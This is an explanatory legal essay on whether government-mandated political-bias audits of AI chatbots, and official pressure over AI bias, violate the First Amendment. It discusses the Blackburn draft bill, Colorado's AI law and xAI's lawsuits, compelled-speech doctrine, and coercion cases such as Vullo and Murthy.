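# Free-Speech and First Amendment Objections to Government-Mandated AI Bias Audits

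## What do bias-audit mandates require, and are a model's answers protected speech?

A bias audit is a structured test of whether an AI system treats people or viewpoints unequally, whose results go to the company, a regulator or the public. American lawmakers first took up these audits because they worried that hiring and lending software might disadvantage people by race or sex. Since 2025, federal officials and some legislators have also complained that chatbots such as ChatGPT favour one political side, and have proposed several ways to detect or penalise this. A political-bias audit looks for unequal treatment based on political views or affiliations rather than race, sex or other protected traits.

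Civil-liberties groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), object to much of what these mandates require under the First Amendment, which forbids the government from abridging the freedom of speech. Much of their case depends on there being speech to protect, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether the text a model generates counts as anyone's speech.

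### The measures in dispute

A bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would require audits of AI systems for political bias. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, proposed in July 2026 to treat it as consumer deception when a developer steers answers toward ideological ends without disclosing it. President Trump's July 2025 order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" sets conditions on the models that federal agencies buy. State and city rules on automated decisions govern software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment.

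Only some of these require an audit. The Blackburn bill does, as does New York City's Local Law 144, which bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects candidates of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by the rate for the most-selected group. Colorado passed a statute in 2024 requiring impact assessments, which are close to an audit, but repealed it before it took effect.

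The two federal executive measures address bias by other means. The FTC proposal prescribes no test and relies on the threat of an enforcement case, which a developer could try to avoid with a prominent disclaimer. The 2025 order works through contract terms, and a vendor may meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user's question.

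### What the First Amendment restricts

The Free Speech Clause restricts only the government. A university may score chatbots for political slant and publish the scores, and a company may audit its own model and retrain it in response, without raising a constitutional question. The Constitution becomes relevant when a government orders the test or attaches a penalty to the result.

Courts then look at what the rule targets. A content-based rule applies to speech because of its subject or message, and ordinarily has to survive strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government interest and a law narrowly tailored to serve it. Viewpoint discrimination, which favours or penalises speech because of the opinion it expresses, is the form of content regulation that courts tolerate least. A law that burdens speech for reasons unrelated to its message usually faces intermediate scrutiny, which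 requires an important interest and means substantially related to it. A law that does not affect speech needs little more than a rational purpose. *Unsettled Law* (2024) gives the example of a ban on AI output that disparages ethnic groups, which could be unconstitutional if the output is speech, whereas the government would have wide latitude if it is not.

A rule against political bias is almost by definition content-based, because applying it requires reading what the model wrote and judging its slant. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) make the same point about "accuracy" in their joint comment to the FTC. They also explain how developers' choices enter a model, which matters to both sides of the dispute.

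A model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. It can then continue a passage plausibly, but it answers questions poorly and may not stop where it should. Developers turn it into a usable assistant through post-training, which shapes how it answers. They teach it to take turns in conversation and give it something like a personality. One common method is to ask people which of several sample answers they prefer and train the model toward their preferences. The groups conclude that there is no neutral, "unaltered" version for a regulator to restore, because nobody can finish post-training without making judgments.

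Supporters of political-bias audits can take this as evidence that developers are responsible for a model's slant and that regulating it is therefore fair. The civil-liberties groups take it as evidence that a person or company with constitutional rights made an editorial choice.

### The case for protection

The joint commenters rely mainly on two Supreme Court decisions. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and gave games full First Amendment protection, even though what appears on the screen depends on what the player does. The joint commenters argue that this answers one obvious objection to protecting chatbots, that no text exists until a user types something.

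*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) comes closer. Florida and Texas had restricted how large social media platforms could remove or demote users' posts. Justice Kagan's majority opinion treated a platform's selection and ordering of other people's posts as the platform's own expression, even though algorithms do the work. Texas had defended its law as a remedy for bias against conservatives. The Court replied that it is not the government's job "to 'un-bias' what it thinks biased". If that principle extends to AI developers, a state could not justify a political-bias rule by a wish to restore balance, the most natural reason for having one.

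The ACLU (2026) argues in its letter to the FTC that the directions in OpenAI's published "model spec", a long document on how ChatGPT should behave, resemble the content standards that the Court protected in *Moody*. The spec tells the model to avoid erotica and gore, to give no help to violent extremist agendas, and to answer factual questions from reliable sources. FIRE takes the broadest position. Its *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech* describes AI as another medium for expression, in which engineers and users practise a craft much as writers and directors do. The group filed a friend-of-the-court brief to that effect in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case about a companion chatbot. It fears that if AI output has no protection, officials could dictate it.

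The most careful version of the argument relies less on the claim that the developer is speaking. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) concede that a company's claim to be speaking through its model may "prove too much". Firms do many things that influence their speech, such as hiring and firing, and not all of them deserve constitutional protection. Models also produce statements that no one at the company wrote or foresaw. A small team that carefully tunes a model to reflect its own opinions has a stronger claim, but it would be hard to draw clear lines based on the degree of human involvement.

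They think courts may be able to avoid the problem by starting with the reader's rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive mailed propaganda from a foreign government, relying on the rights of the addressee, not the sender. A ban on Aristotle would likewise violate the rights of people who want to read him, even though dead authors have no constitutional rights. By the same reasoning, a state law against AI output that criticises the government would violate users' rights whether or not anyone at the AI company intended the criticism. Users also have a claim as speakers, because they use these tools for research and drafting, and courts already protect the use of cameras and recorders to gather material for later speech.

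Volokh (2024) observes in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* that even if AI text is protected speech, the established exceptions, including defamation, would apply to it as they do to human writing.

### The case against

The opposing camp argues that AI output has no speaker. The fullest statement of this view is *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024), an article by the law professor Peter Salib. Salib argues that an AI system has no constitutional rights, so its output cannot be its own protected speech. The output is not the user's speech either, just as a person's reply to a question is not the speech of whoever asked it. It is also not the developer's speech, because the designers of a general chatbot build something able to produce almost any statement, including many they have never thought of and would reject. Video game designers, by contrast, set out to convey a particular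 story and world, so Salib considers *Brown* a poor precedent. His motive is the practical concern that safety rules for powerful models may fail in court if output counts as fully protected speech.

Other scholars reach similar conclusions for different reasons. Dan Burk compares AI text to patterns in clouds or the sound in a seashell, which people may find meaningful although no one put a meaning there. Lawrence Lessig would deny protection where no individual programmed the substance of an algorithm's output. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) disputes the listener argument on the ground that hearing a tree fall in a forest does not make the crash a form of speech. It concludes that a listener alone is not enough and that intention remains essential. Volokh and his co-authors would answer that a communication's value to its reader does not depend on who or what composed it.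 *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) goes further, contending that withholding protection would erase the human agency involved in using these systems.

The camps disagree less about political bias than about most other subjects. Salib thinks output still has some protection, because courts also protect activities such as listening that make free speech possible, though he regards that protection as weaker and more open to safety regulation. Under his approach, a rule against helping users build weapons might well survive, but a rule written to change which political opinions citizens encounter is much harder to defend, because it interferes with the interest that the right to listen serves. Whether the developer is a speaker matters more in disputes over what a company must disclose or certify about its own product.

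*Moody* also supports the developers less firmly than its most quotable lines suggest. The Court sent both cases back without striking down either state's law, because the lower courts had not examined the full range of services the laws covered. In a footnote, the majority declined to address feeds that respond solely to users' online behaviour, without independent content standards. Justice Barrett, who joined the majority, wrote separately about AI. In her view, a person who designs an algorithm to carry out a chosen editorial policy is plainly making a choice. But if a platform's owners ask a large language model to remove whatever is "hateful", she reasoned, the model may be the one deciding what that means, and it is less clear that a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice.

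A model spec hundreds of lines long looks like the first situation. An answer about a candidate that nobody at the company anticipated, and that may change when the user rephrases the question, looks more like the second. A political-bias audit would collect many answers of the second kind, but any order to correct the pattern would also affect the developer's written policies and training choices.

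### What courts have decided

Sceptics cite the *Garcia* decision most. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her fourteen-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to treat the output as speech at that stage, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. She did allow the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. *The Mutations of Machine Speech* (2026) places the case between two legal views of AI, as a speaker and as a product that can mislead or manipulate. The ruling is narrower than either view, since it found the company's argument undeveloped at the outset of the lawsuit. It came from one trial judge, and other courts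 do not have to follow it.

By contrast, federal courts in California, in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), and Hawaii, in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), ruled against state restrictions on deceptive AI-made election content. The ACLU cites both decisions to argue that AI-generated political speech is protected. The challengers were people and publications using AI to make their own satire. The decisions establish that a human speaker does not lose protection by using a new tool, but they leave open whether a chatbot's unedited answer is its developer's speech.

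In another 2026 case, xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sued in July to block a Minnesota ban on technology that makes realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs, calling the ban a content-based restriction on speech. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the court refused a preliminary injunction in September, primarily because xAI had waited about three months after the law's passage to sue and had shown no irreparable harm. A ruling on those grounds offers little guidance on whether a model's political answers are protected speech. xAI appealed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* (2026), which introduces an article by the law professor Evelyn Aswad, describes scholars as still divided over the rights of both users and creators.

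### Answers and decisions

The ACLU proposes a way to regulate some AI without first settling that dispute, by separating expression from conduct. Under this distinction, a developer's rules for how a chatbot answers a question about immigration are editorial decisions, while using software to rank job applicants or reject a tenant produces a decision about a person. Anti-discrimination law has long governed such decisions when humans make them.

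The precedent is *Pittsburgh Press Co. v. Pittsburgh Commission on Human Relations* (1973), in which the Supreme Court let a city stop a newspaper from sorting help-wanted advertisements into separate columns for men and women. Discrimination in hiring was illegal commercial activity, and printing it did not make it protected speech. The ACLU also points to *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), in which a federal court let a discrimination claim proceed against the maker of an applicant-screening tool. The plaintiff had been turned down for more than one hundred jobs.

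The ACLU therefore concludes that Local Law 144 raises no First Amendment concern. That seems right about the core of the law, because the auditor counts how often a tool advances different groups of applicants and doesn't have to judge an opinion. However, the letter covers the question in only one clause, and the city also requires employers to publish selection rates and similar facts about a tool's performance. The ACLU's conclusion is easier to accept because employers publish these facts rather than a verdict on whether a chatbot treats conservatives fairly.

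The distinction depends on how a system is used, not on the form of its output. If an employer pastes fifty résumés into a general chatbot and asks for the best five, the reply will be ordinary prose, but on the ACLU's account, relying on it to choose whom to interview is still conduct. Regulating the developer is a harder problem. The same model ranks the résumés and discusses affirmative action, so a legal duty aimed at one task may push the developer to retrain the model in ways that alter the other.

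### xAI's suit against Colorado

That problem led xAI to sue Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on April 9, 2026 over Senate Bill 24-205, the state's 2024 AI statute. The statute applied to AI that made, or heavily influenced, a "consequential decision" about a person, such as whether to offer them a job, a home or a loan (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). Developers and the businesses deploying their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unintended disparities between groups. Developers had to disclose how they trained a system and what risks of discrimination it carried, and deployers had to assess its impact. The statute exempted systems whose sole purpose was to widen a pool of applicants or customers to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

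xAI brought six constitutional claims. Under the First Amendment it alleged that the statute compelled speech, discriminated by content and viewpoint, and burdened the speech rights of users. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) quotes the complaint's central charge, that developers would have to "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems". The diversity exemption gave the viewpoint claim its best material, because the state appeared to forbid unequal treatment for some purposes and allow it for others. The company's remaining claims rested on vagueness, equal protection and the Commerce Clause, which limits state interference with interstate trade.

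Under the distinction the ACLU draws, much of the speech claim looks weak. A duty of care over mortgage and hiring decisions regulates what happens to borrowers and applicants. The exemption may raise equal protection problems, but it concerned whom a business may favour, not what anyone may say. One provision did regulate speech. The 2024 statute excluded question-answering chatbots from its list of high-risk systems only if a use policy prohibited "discriminatory or harmful" content, so a developer that wanted the exclusion had to adopt a rule about what its chatbot could say.

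The Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side on April 24, but it based its argument on the Equal Protection Clause. It argued that Colorado pushed companies to consider race and sex in order to avoid disparities, and that the state permitted discrimination in the name of diversity (Justice Department, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) also attributed the First Amendment argument to the department, but the department's own announcement does not support this. Procedure helps explain the focus on equal protection, since the order admitting the United States to the case, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, relied on a provision of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that entitles the government to intervene in equal-protection cases of general public importance.

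Colorado Governor Jared Polis then signed Senate Bill 26-189 on May 14, replacing the disputed law's 2024 provisions with a narrower set whose duties start on January 1, 2027. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, mandatory risk-management programmes and impact assessments, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*. Under the new provisions, as described in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), developers must give deployers documentation on a system's intended uses, categories of training data and known limitations. Deployers must tell people when such a system helps make a decision about them, and explain its role within thirty days of an adverse outcome. The affected person may correct wrong data and ask for human review.

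News coverage has not always reflected the repeal of Colorado's AI law. Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026) gave the old start date more than three weeks after the repeal. In July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported on a federal proposal that singled out the law after its repeal.

The new text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), comes close to writing the ACLU's distinction into law. It excludes a chatbot that answers questions or generates content if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its use policy forbids using its content in them. The condition now concerns how people use the chatbot's answers rather than what it may say, which leaves a general-purpose product such as Grok largely outside the act unless xAI offers it for screening people.

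The lawsuit is still pending but on hold. A magistrate judge's order of April 27 barred the attorney general from starting enforcement over violations that occur up to fourteen days after a ruling on xAI's planned motion for a preliminary injunction. The order also covers any replacement law enacted in the same legislative session. xAI must file that motion, with an amended complaint if it needs one, within 28 days after the state adopts final rules. The docket showed no such motion in mid-November. Colorado's rules were still an interim draft at a public hearing on October 26. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, expected the final version only shortly before January. EPIC's *Colorado legislature again amends landmark AI law* suggests that the replacement may make some or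 all of xAI's claims moot. Now that the duty of care and the diversity exemption are gone, the most likely remaining target for a speech claim is the requirement that developers document their products' known harmful uses and limitations in their own words.

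## Would a required political-bias audit compel speech?

The most direct proposal for a political-bias audit is Title VIII of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a draft bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn's office published in 2026. An independent third party would audit every "high-risk" AI system each year to detect "any viewpoint discrimination or discrimination based on political affiliation".

The government compels speech when it requires a private party to say something it would not otherwise say. Courts ordinarily apply strict scrutiny to such requirements, but they treat some required disclosures much more leniently. An audit would place several demands on a company, and courts would not apply the same test to all of them.

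### The Blackburn draft

The draft defines a high-risk system as one that, because of where it operates, poses a significant risk to health, safety, rights or economic security. It gives education, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples and lets the FTC decide which systems qualify. This category fits political bias poorly. Software that balances the load on a power grid could need an annual check for viewpoint discrimination, while a general chatbot that millions of people ask about elections would be exempt unless the FTC found that it posed one of the listed risks. Neither Title VIII nor the bill's general definitions explain what viewpoint discrimination means.

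The system's provider would have to send the FTC a report on the results within 180 days of each audit. Title VIII would not require the provider to publish the report or change the system. A provider that skipped the audit would face the penalties for breaking an FTC rule against unfair or deceptive practices, which can exceed $50,000 per violation. Companies above a size set by the FTC would also have to give all their staff annual ethics training from the FTC's curriculum. The training has attracted less notice than the audit, but it would require private companies to teach material written by the government.

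The proposal is still a discussion draft with no bill number. Roll Call (2026) reported that it was nearly 300 pages long when Blackburn released it in March. Tennessee voters elected her governor in November, and she must resign from the Senate to take office, according to Associated Press' *Republican Marsha Blackburn wins election for governor in Tennessee* (2026). The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the audit will probably need another sponsor.

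Senator Marsha Blackburn presents the audit as protection for conservatives. Her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as a response to a "consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures". Her article the following month, *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), said the bill would promote "viewpoint diversity" and compared technology companies with the makers of aircraft and coffee pots, who must sell safe products. The article describes evaluations covering protected characteristics in general, but the draft requires testing only for political bias, so a hiring tool that rejected every woman could pass.

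Mike Davis of the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, supports the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. He objects to state rules on algorithmic discrimination because they "force false outputs" (Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*). Civil-liberties groups make nearly the same complaint about government efforts to correct political bias.

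### Three tests for required disclosures

The *First Amendment Tech Transparency Roadmap* (Branum, 2025) is a guide from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group in Washington, for legislators who want transparency laws to survive court challenges. It sorts required disclosures by what they reveal.

Disclosures about conduct that the government already regulates get the most lenient review. For example, a law could require a company that screens job applicants with AI to submit evidence that it complies with federal employment-discrimination law, as long as the requirement is rationally related to a legitimate government interest unrelated to speech.

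Requirements to disclose facts about a product or service usually fall under the Zauderer standard. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to disclose this. Under the standard, a government may compel "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Many courts also accept health and safety as reasons for requiring disclosure.

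The strictest review applies to what Branum calls "speech about speech", a disclosure closely tied to expression that the First Amendment fully protects, such as a newspaper's or platform's editorial decisions. The roadmap's example is a law requiring an AI developer to disclose its policies and training procedures for preventing hate speech or political misinformation. Such a law may face strict scrutiny.

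A required disclosure can be accurate and still not receive the lenient treatment. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), North Carolina required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached the charities. Although the figure was factual, the Supreme Court struck down the requirement because the disclosure was inseparable from the fundraisers' protected appeals.

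### Opening the system to the auditor

Suppose the FTC classifies two products as high-risk: a tool that ranks job applicants and a chatbot that tutors students in history. Under Title VIII, each provider must give the auditor all relevant information, access to its networks and systems, and an honest account of the relevant facts.

For the ranking tool, this resembles an ordinary inspection of business records. In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), the Supreme Court required a university to hand over confidential tenure reviews to the agency that enforces employment-discrimination law, rejecting the university's claim of academic freedom. Ranking applicants is conduct under the ACLU's distinction between speech and conduct.

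However, the university had to obey a federal ban on discrimination by race, sex and national origin, while federal law generally lets private employers prefer applicants of one party. Some states forbid this. Branum advises legislators to tie a disclosure as closely as possible to an underlying rule like the ban the university faced. Title VIII would require an audit for political discrimination without prohibiting the discrimination itself, so even the hiring audit lacks a clear federal rule to support it.

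The tutor's developer has a stronger objection. Its relevant material could include drafts of the model's written policies, instructions to the people who rate sample answers, and messages in which staff argued over how to describe a disputed war. In *Herbert v. Lando* (1979), the Supreme Court warned against laws that expose the editorial process to examination merely to satisfy curiosity or serve some general public interest. But the Court let a retired army officer who was suing for libel question a television producer about editorial decisions, because the officer had to prove the producer's state of mind. An annual inspection with no suspected injury looks more like what the Court warned against. The government could answer that only a private auditor would see the internal material and the FTC would receive just the results.

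### Choosing a standard of neutrality

The auditor now has to decide what an unbiased tutor would say. Suppose it asks the tutor for 100 essays arguing for tighter immigration limits and 100 arguing for looser ones, and the tutor refuses twelve of the first group and four of the second. Those counts are facts about that set of requests, but the auditor has to judge whether the two groups were otherwise equivalent before calling the difference viewpoint discrimination. The first group may have contained more slurs, for example.

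The difficulty is greater when the tutor answers. An auditor could require it to describe both parties' positions with equal length and warmth, to agree with the average voter, or to follow the evidence even where it favours one side. A model could pass one of these tests and fail another.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue in their joint comment to the FTC that a single fact in an answer can be right or wrong, but that there is no clear way to call the overall behaviour of a language model or a search engine accurate. They also cite David Rozado and Philip Tetlock, who warned in 2026 that even a representative panel of human raters would reproduce the prevailing assumptions of its society. A developer therefore could not solve the problem by letting a cross-section of the public define neutrality.

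Although an audit standard does not itself compel speech, it determines whether the resulting report contains facts or opinions. Title VIII leaves the choice of standard to the auditor. If a provider can pick an auditor whose method it likes, the law intrudes less on the provider's views, but users learn less from comparing results. If the FTC rejects methods it considers too forgiving, it will in effect define political neutrality.

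### Reporting to the FTC

Two 2024 Ninth Circuit decisions offer the closest guidance on the report. Their reasoning binds federal trial courts in California, where many leading AI developers are based.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a California law that required large social media companies to report to the state's attorney general on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. California defended the law as a transparency measure. The Ninth Circuit held that the reports would force companies to reveal opinions on contested political questions, that the reports were not commercial speech, and that the provisions probably failed strict scrutiny. The state could have required less disclosure, since X had not challenged the duty to post its existing terms of service.

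*NetChoice v. Bonta* involved a different California law, which required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful or potentially harmful content, and to plan how to reduce that risk. The attorney general could demand these assessments, but the law kept them confidential. The Ninth Circuit still found that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment, because it compelled companies to give opinions about harm and enlisted them in limiting what children could see. Sending the Title VIII report to an agency instead of the public therefore isn't enough alone to avoid a compelled-speech challenge.

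The government's best argument for distinguishing the two California cases is that the companies in them had to state their own opinions. Under Title VIII, the provider would pass on an auditor's findings, and the draft does not prevent it from adding that the auditor is wrong. But the company must still commission the auditor's judgment, supply the evidence for it and submit it under threat of penalties. A table of refusal rates would raise fewer problems than a finding that the tutor discriminates against conservatives. A court that follows the two California rulings would probably apply strict scrutiny to a chatbot audit requirement if the report has to reach a political verdict.

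Strict scrutiny would also require the government to explain why it needs the company's help. Officials and academics can already ask public chatbots political questions and publish the answers. Outside tests reveal less than an audit would about unreleased versions or training data, but the government would have to show why those gaps justify making an audit compulsory.

### Publishing the result

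Title VIII neither orders publication of the reports nor makes them confidential. Members of the public could request them, subject to the usual exemptions for trade secrets and confidential business information. Elsewhere, the draft expressly protects confidential material that companies voluntarily give to a federal standards centre.

If Congress added a duty to post each result on the tutor's home page, the government would defend it as a product disclosure under *Zauderer*. The first obstacle would be *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about the state's free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion was a controversial topic. It also noted that California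 could have informed women through its own publicity campaign. Unlicensed centres had to disclose that they were unlicensed. Although this was a fact about the centres themselves, the Court found the requirement unduly burdensome and the harm it was meant to prevent hypothetical.

A statement about the tutor's political bias would at least describe the company's own product, but its truth would probably be as disputed as the politics. A similar problem arose in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015). A federal rule required companies to investigate whether their products contained minerals that financed armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Companies that could not rule this out had to say that their products had not been found to be "DRC conflict free". The federal appeals court in Washington held that this requirement forced companies to condemn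 themselves. The manufacturers had raised no First Amendment objection to the rest of the disclosure scheme, which included an independent private audit in some cases, so the case casts more doubt on a compulsory public label than on an inspection.

Branum's roadmap includes two compelled-speech cases with opposite outcomes. One federal appeals court let Berkeley require mobile-phone retailers to tell customers about federal limits on radio-frequency exposure. Another struck down an Illinois law requiring an "18" sticker on sexually explicit video games, because deciding which games deserved it was a matter of opinion. A statement that a chatbot favours the left is closer to the sticker than to the radio-frequency notice.

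FIRE opposes compelled disclaimers on AI-generated expression more broadly, arguing that the freedom to speak includes the freedom to leave out the government's message. The joint commenters similarly object to the disclaimer in the FTC's proposal, calling it a forced profession of belief. CDT is more open to disclosure requirements. In its roadmap, it lists a notice that a subscription chatbot's answers come from AI and may contain errors among those likely to get *Zauderer* review.

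The government may also be unable to defend the label as a way to restore political balance. Even the lenient standard requires a legitimate interest, and Branum warns that "ideological balance" may not qualify. The press release's promise to protect conservatives would help a company challenging the law, although Title VIII's text applies equally to bias against either side.

### Requiring a correction

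The greatest constitutional difficulty would arise if Congress ordered the tutor's developer to retrain the model until an auditor called it neutral, which the draft does not do. Such an order would regulate the answers themselves to make them neutral. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court rejected that aim for social media feeds, and strict scrutiny would almost certainly apply if a court treated the answers as protected speech. An order to stop the ranking tool from penalising applicants for party membership would be much easier to defend, because it would regulate hiring.

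The report could still harm the developer even without a duty to correct the model. Title VIII preserves the FTC's powers under other laws, so an unfavourable audit could become evidence in a deception case. A company might retrain its model to avoid that risk without being ordered to.

### What a law could require instead

The joint commenters do not oppose every required disclosure. They think some auditing and transparency rules would probably survive a First Amendment challenge if they call for facts closely tied to the product and do not make a developer adopt the government's view of a disputed question.

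Their simplest candidate is the model card, a short technical description somewhat like a nutrition label. Many developers already publish one, though the content varies widely. They also suggest requiring developers to disclose existing system prompts. Users would then see some of the instructions that steer a chatbot's answers, and the developer would not have to write anything new or admit to an ideology. The comment cites a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some transparency about system prompts.

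A requirement to disclose system prompts could still be challenged, because a prompt may contain the kind of rules on hate speech and political misinformation whose forced disclosure CDT expects to receive heightened review. The requirement is easier to defend because the text already exists, but it could still force a company to reveal an editorial decision. Requiring the whole prompt would avoid singling out political content, but it would reveal only part of a model's slant, since much of that comes from training.

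The joint commenters' third candidate is performance on established benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They doubt that current benchmarks are sound enough to require. One review they cite, by Andrew Bean and colleagues, found weaknesses in nearly every benchmark paper it examined. Many papers poorly defined the quality they meant to measure, or didn't define it at all, and few used statistical tests. The commenters think benchmarks could be used sooner to check claims that companies choose to make. A developer that advertises its chatbot as politically even-handed could be required to produce evidence, because it made the claim first.

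California's AB 2013 tests the factual approach. Since January 2026 it has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, including its sources, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and when they collected it. xAI sued, arguing that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets. A federal judge was cautious about the merits but refused a preliminary injunction, which left the law in force without a final decision on whether it is constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

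Even so, the case shows why requiring facts is easier to defend than requiring opinions. A developer can say whether it bought a dataset without deciding whether the books in it lean left. If AB 2013 also required an estimate of how much the data biased the model politically, xAI could argue that California was demanding an opinion, as the state had in *X Corp.* The joint comment quotes a June 2026 *Lawfare* article in which Bahrad Sokhansanj and Mackenzie Arnold considered laws on training-data sources easier to defend than laws requiring "assessments of possible bias". They also warned that some courts appear to be rethinking mandatory corporate disclosure, so even a list of facts might not get lenient review.

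### Whether an independent auditor solves the problem

Supporters of audits can reply that measuring a chatbot's bias does not dictate its answers. A developer could dispute a poor result and leave the model unchanged, while users who care about political slant could choose another product. Third-party audits might also avoid some problems with direct disclosure to the state. Officials who check a publisher's disclosures themselves have to examine its editorial decisions and may punish decisions they dislike. An independent auditor could verify the facts without giving officials access to those decisions.

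This works best where the auditor has an agreed method. Under New York City's hiring law, two competent auditors with the same records should calculate the same selection rates. A financial auditor applies accounting rules that the company and its investors know in advance. The Blackburn draft uses the language of financial auditing, "reasonable level of assurance", but no comparable rules exist for judging political neutrality. Two honest auditors could disagree about whether the same history tutor is biased, because one expects equal treatment of both parties and the other expects answers to follow the evidence.

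An auditor's independence protects the developer's internal records from officials, which answers part of the objection to access. But it does little to make a political judgment factual, and Title VIII would still require the company to obtain that judgment every year and send it to an agency whose leaders the president appoints.

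## When does official pressure over AI bias become unlawful coercion?

Officials can influence how a chatbot discusses politics without an audit law. A state attorney general can write to the developer, or a regulator can announce that certain answers may break an existing law. Lawyers call this jawboning, which means informal pressure by officials on private parties to change or suppress speech. Much of it is legal, because officials may criticise a company and try to persuade it to change its product. They violate the First Amendment when they threaten punishment to suppress speech that they could not ban directly.

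### From *Bantam Books* to *Vullo*

In the 1950s Rhode Island set up a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth, which sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for readers under eighteen. The commission could not ban a book or fine anyone, but its notices thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions to the attorney general. Police officers also visited to ask what the distributors had done about the lists. One distributor pulled the books, and the publishers sued. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the scheme was unconstitutional censorship, even though the distributor had a legal right to ignore the notices.

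The Court returned to the question in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers and banks in New York, was investigating NRA-endorsed insurance policies that broke state law, partly by covering intentional criminal acts. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, she met executives from the insurance market Lloyd's. According to the NRA, she offered to go easy on unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. She also published letters urging insurers and banks to reconsider their ties to the NRA. Several insurers cut those ties.

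The justices ruled unanimously that the NRA had stated a valid First Amendment claim. The case was at an early stage, so they assumed that its allegations were true. Justice Sotomayor's opinion discussed four factors that lower courts use to distinguish coercion from persuasion:

- the official's wording and tone
- whether the official has regulatory power over the recipient
- whether the recipient took the message as a threat
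- whether the official mentioned adverse consequences

No single factor decides a case. Although the insurance policies were illegal and Vullo could enforce insurance law, she could not use that power to punish the NRA's advocacy.

The NRA gained little for itself, because in July 2025 the federal appeals court in New York held that Vullo had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law. The court thought a reasonable official in 2018 might not have known that *Bantam Books* covered pressure on a group's insurers. The Supreme Court has since ruled on such pressure, so an official who tried the same thing today would find immunity harder to claim.

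### Who can sue

In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), decided a month after *Vullo*, the Court made it much harder to sue over government pressure on someone else. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users claimed that the Biden administration had pushed platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The Court rejected the case 6–3 without deciding whether officials had coerced anyone.

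In *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court held that the states and social media users who sued lacked standing, which requires an injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Justice Barrett's majority opinion found that the plaintiffs could not tie a particular official's pressure to a particular platform's decision about their posts. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate such posts and had started doing so before many of the officials' contacts with them. Because the plaintiffs wanted an injunction, they also had to show that the same officials were likely to harm them again. Justice Alito wrote in dissent that at least one of the users had shown enough to establish standing.

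The Trump administration settled the litigation in 2026 by agreeing to a consent decree that bars several federal health and security bodies from threatening platforms over the plaintiffs' posts. No court decided after a full trial whether the original pressure was unlawful.

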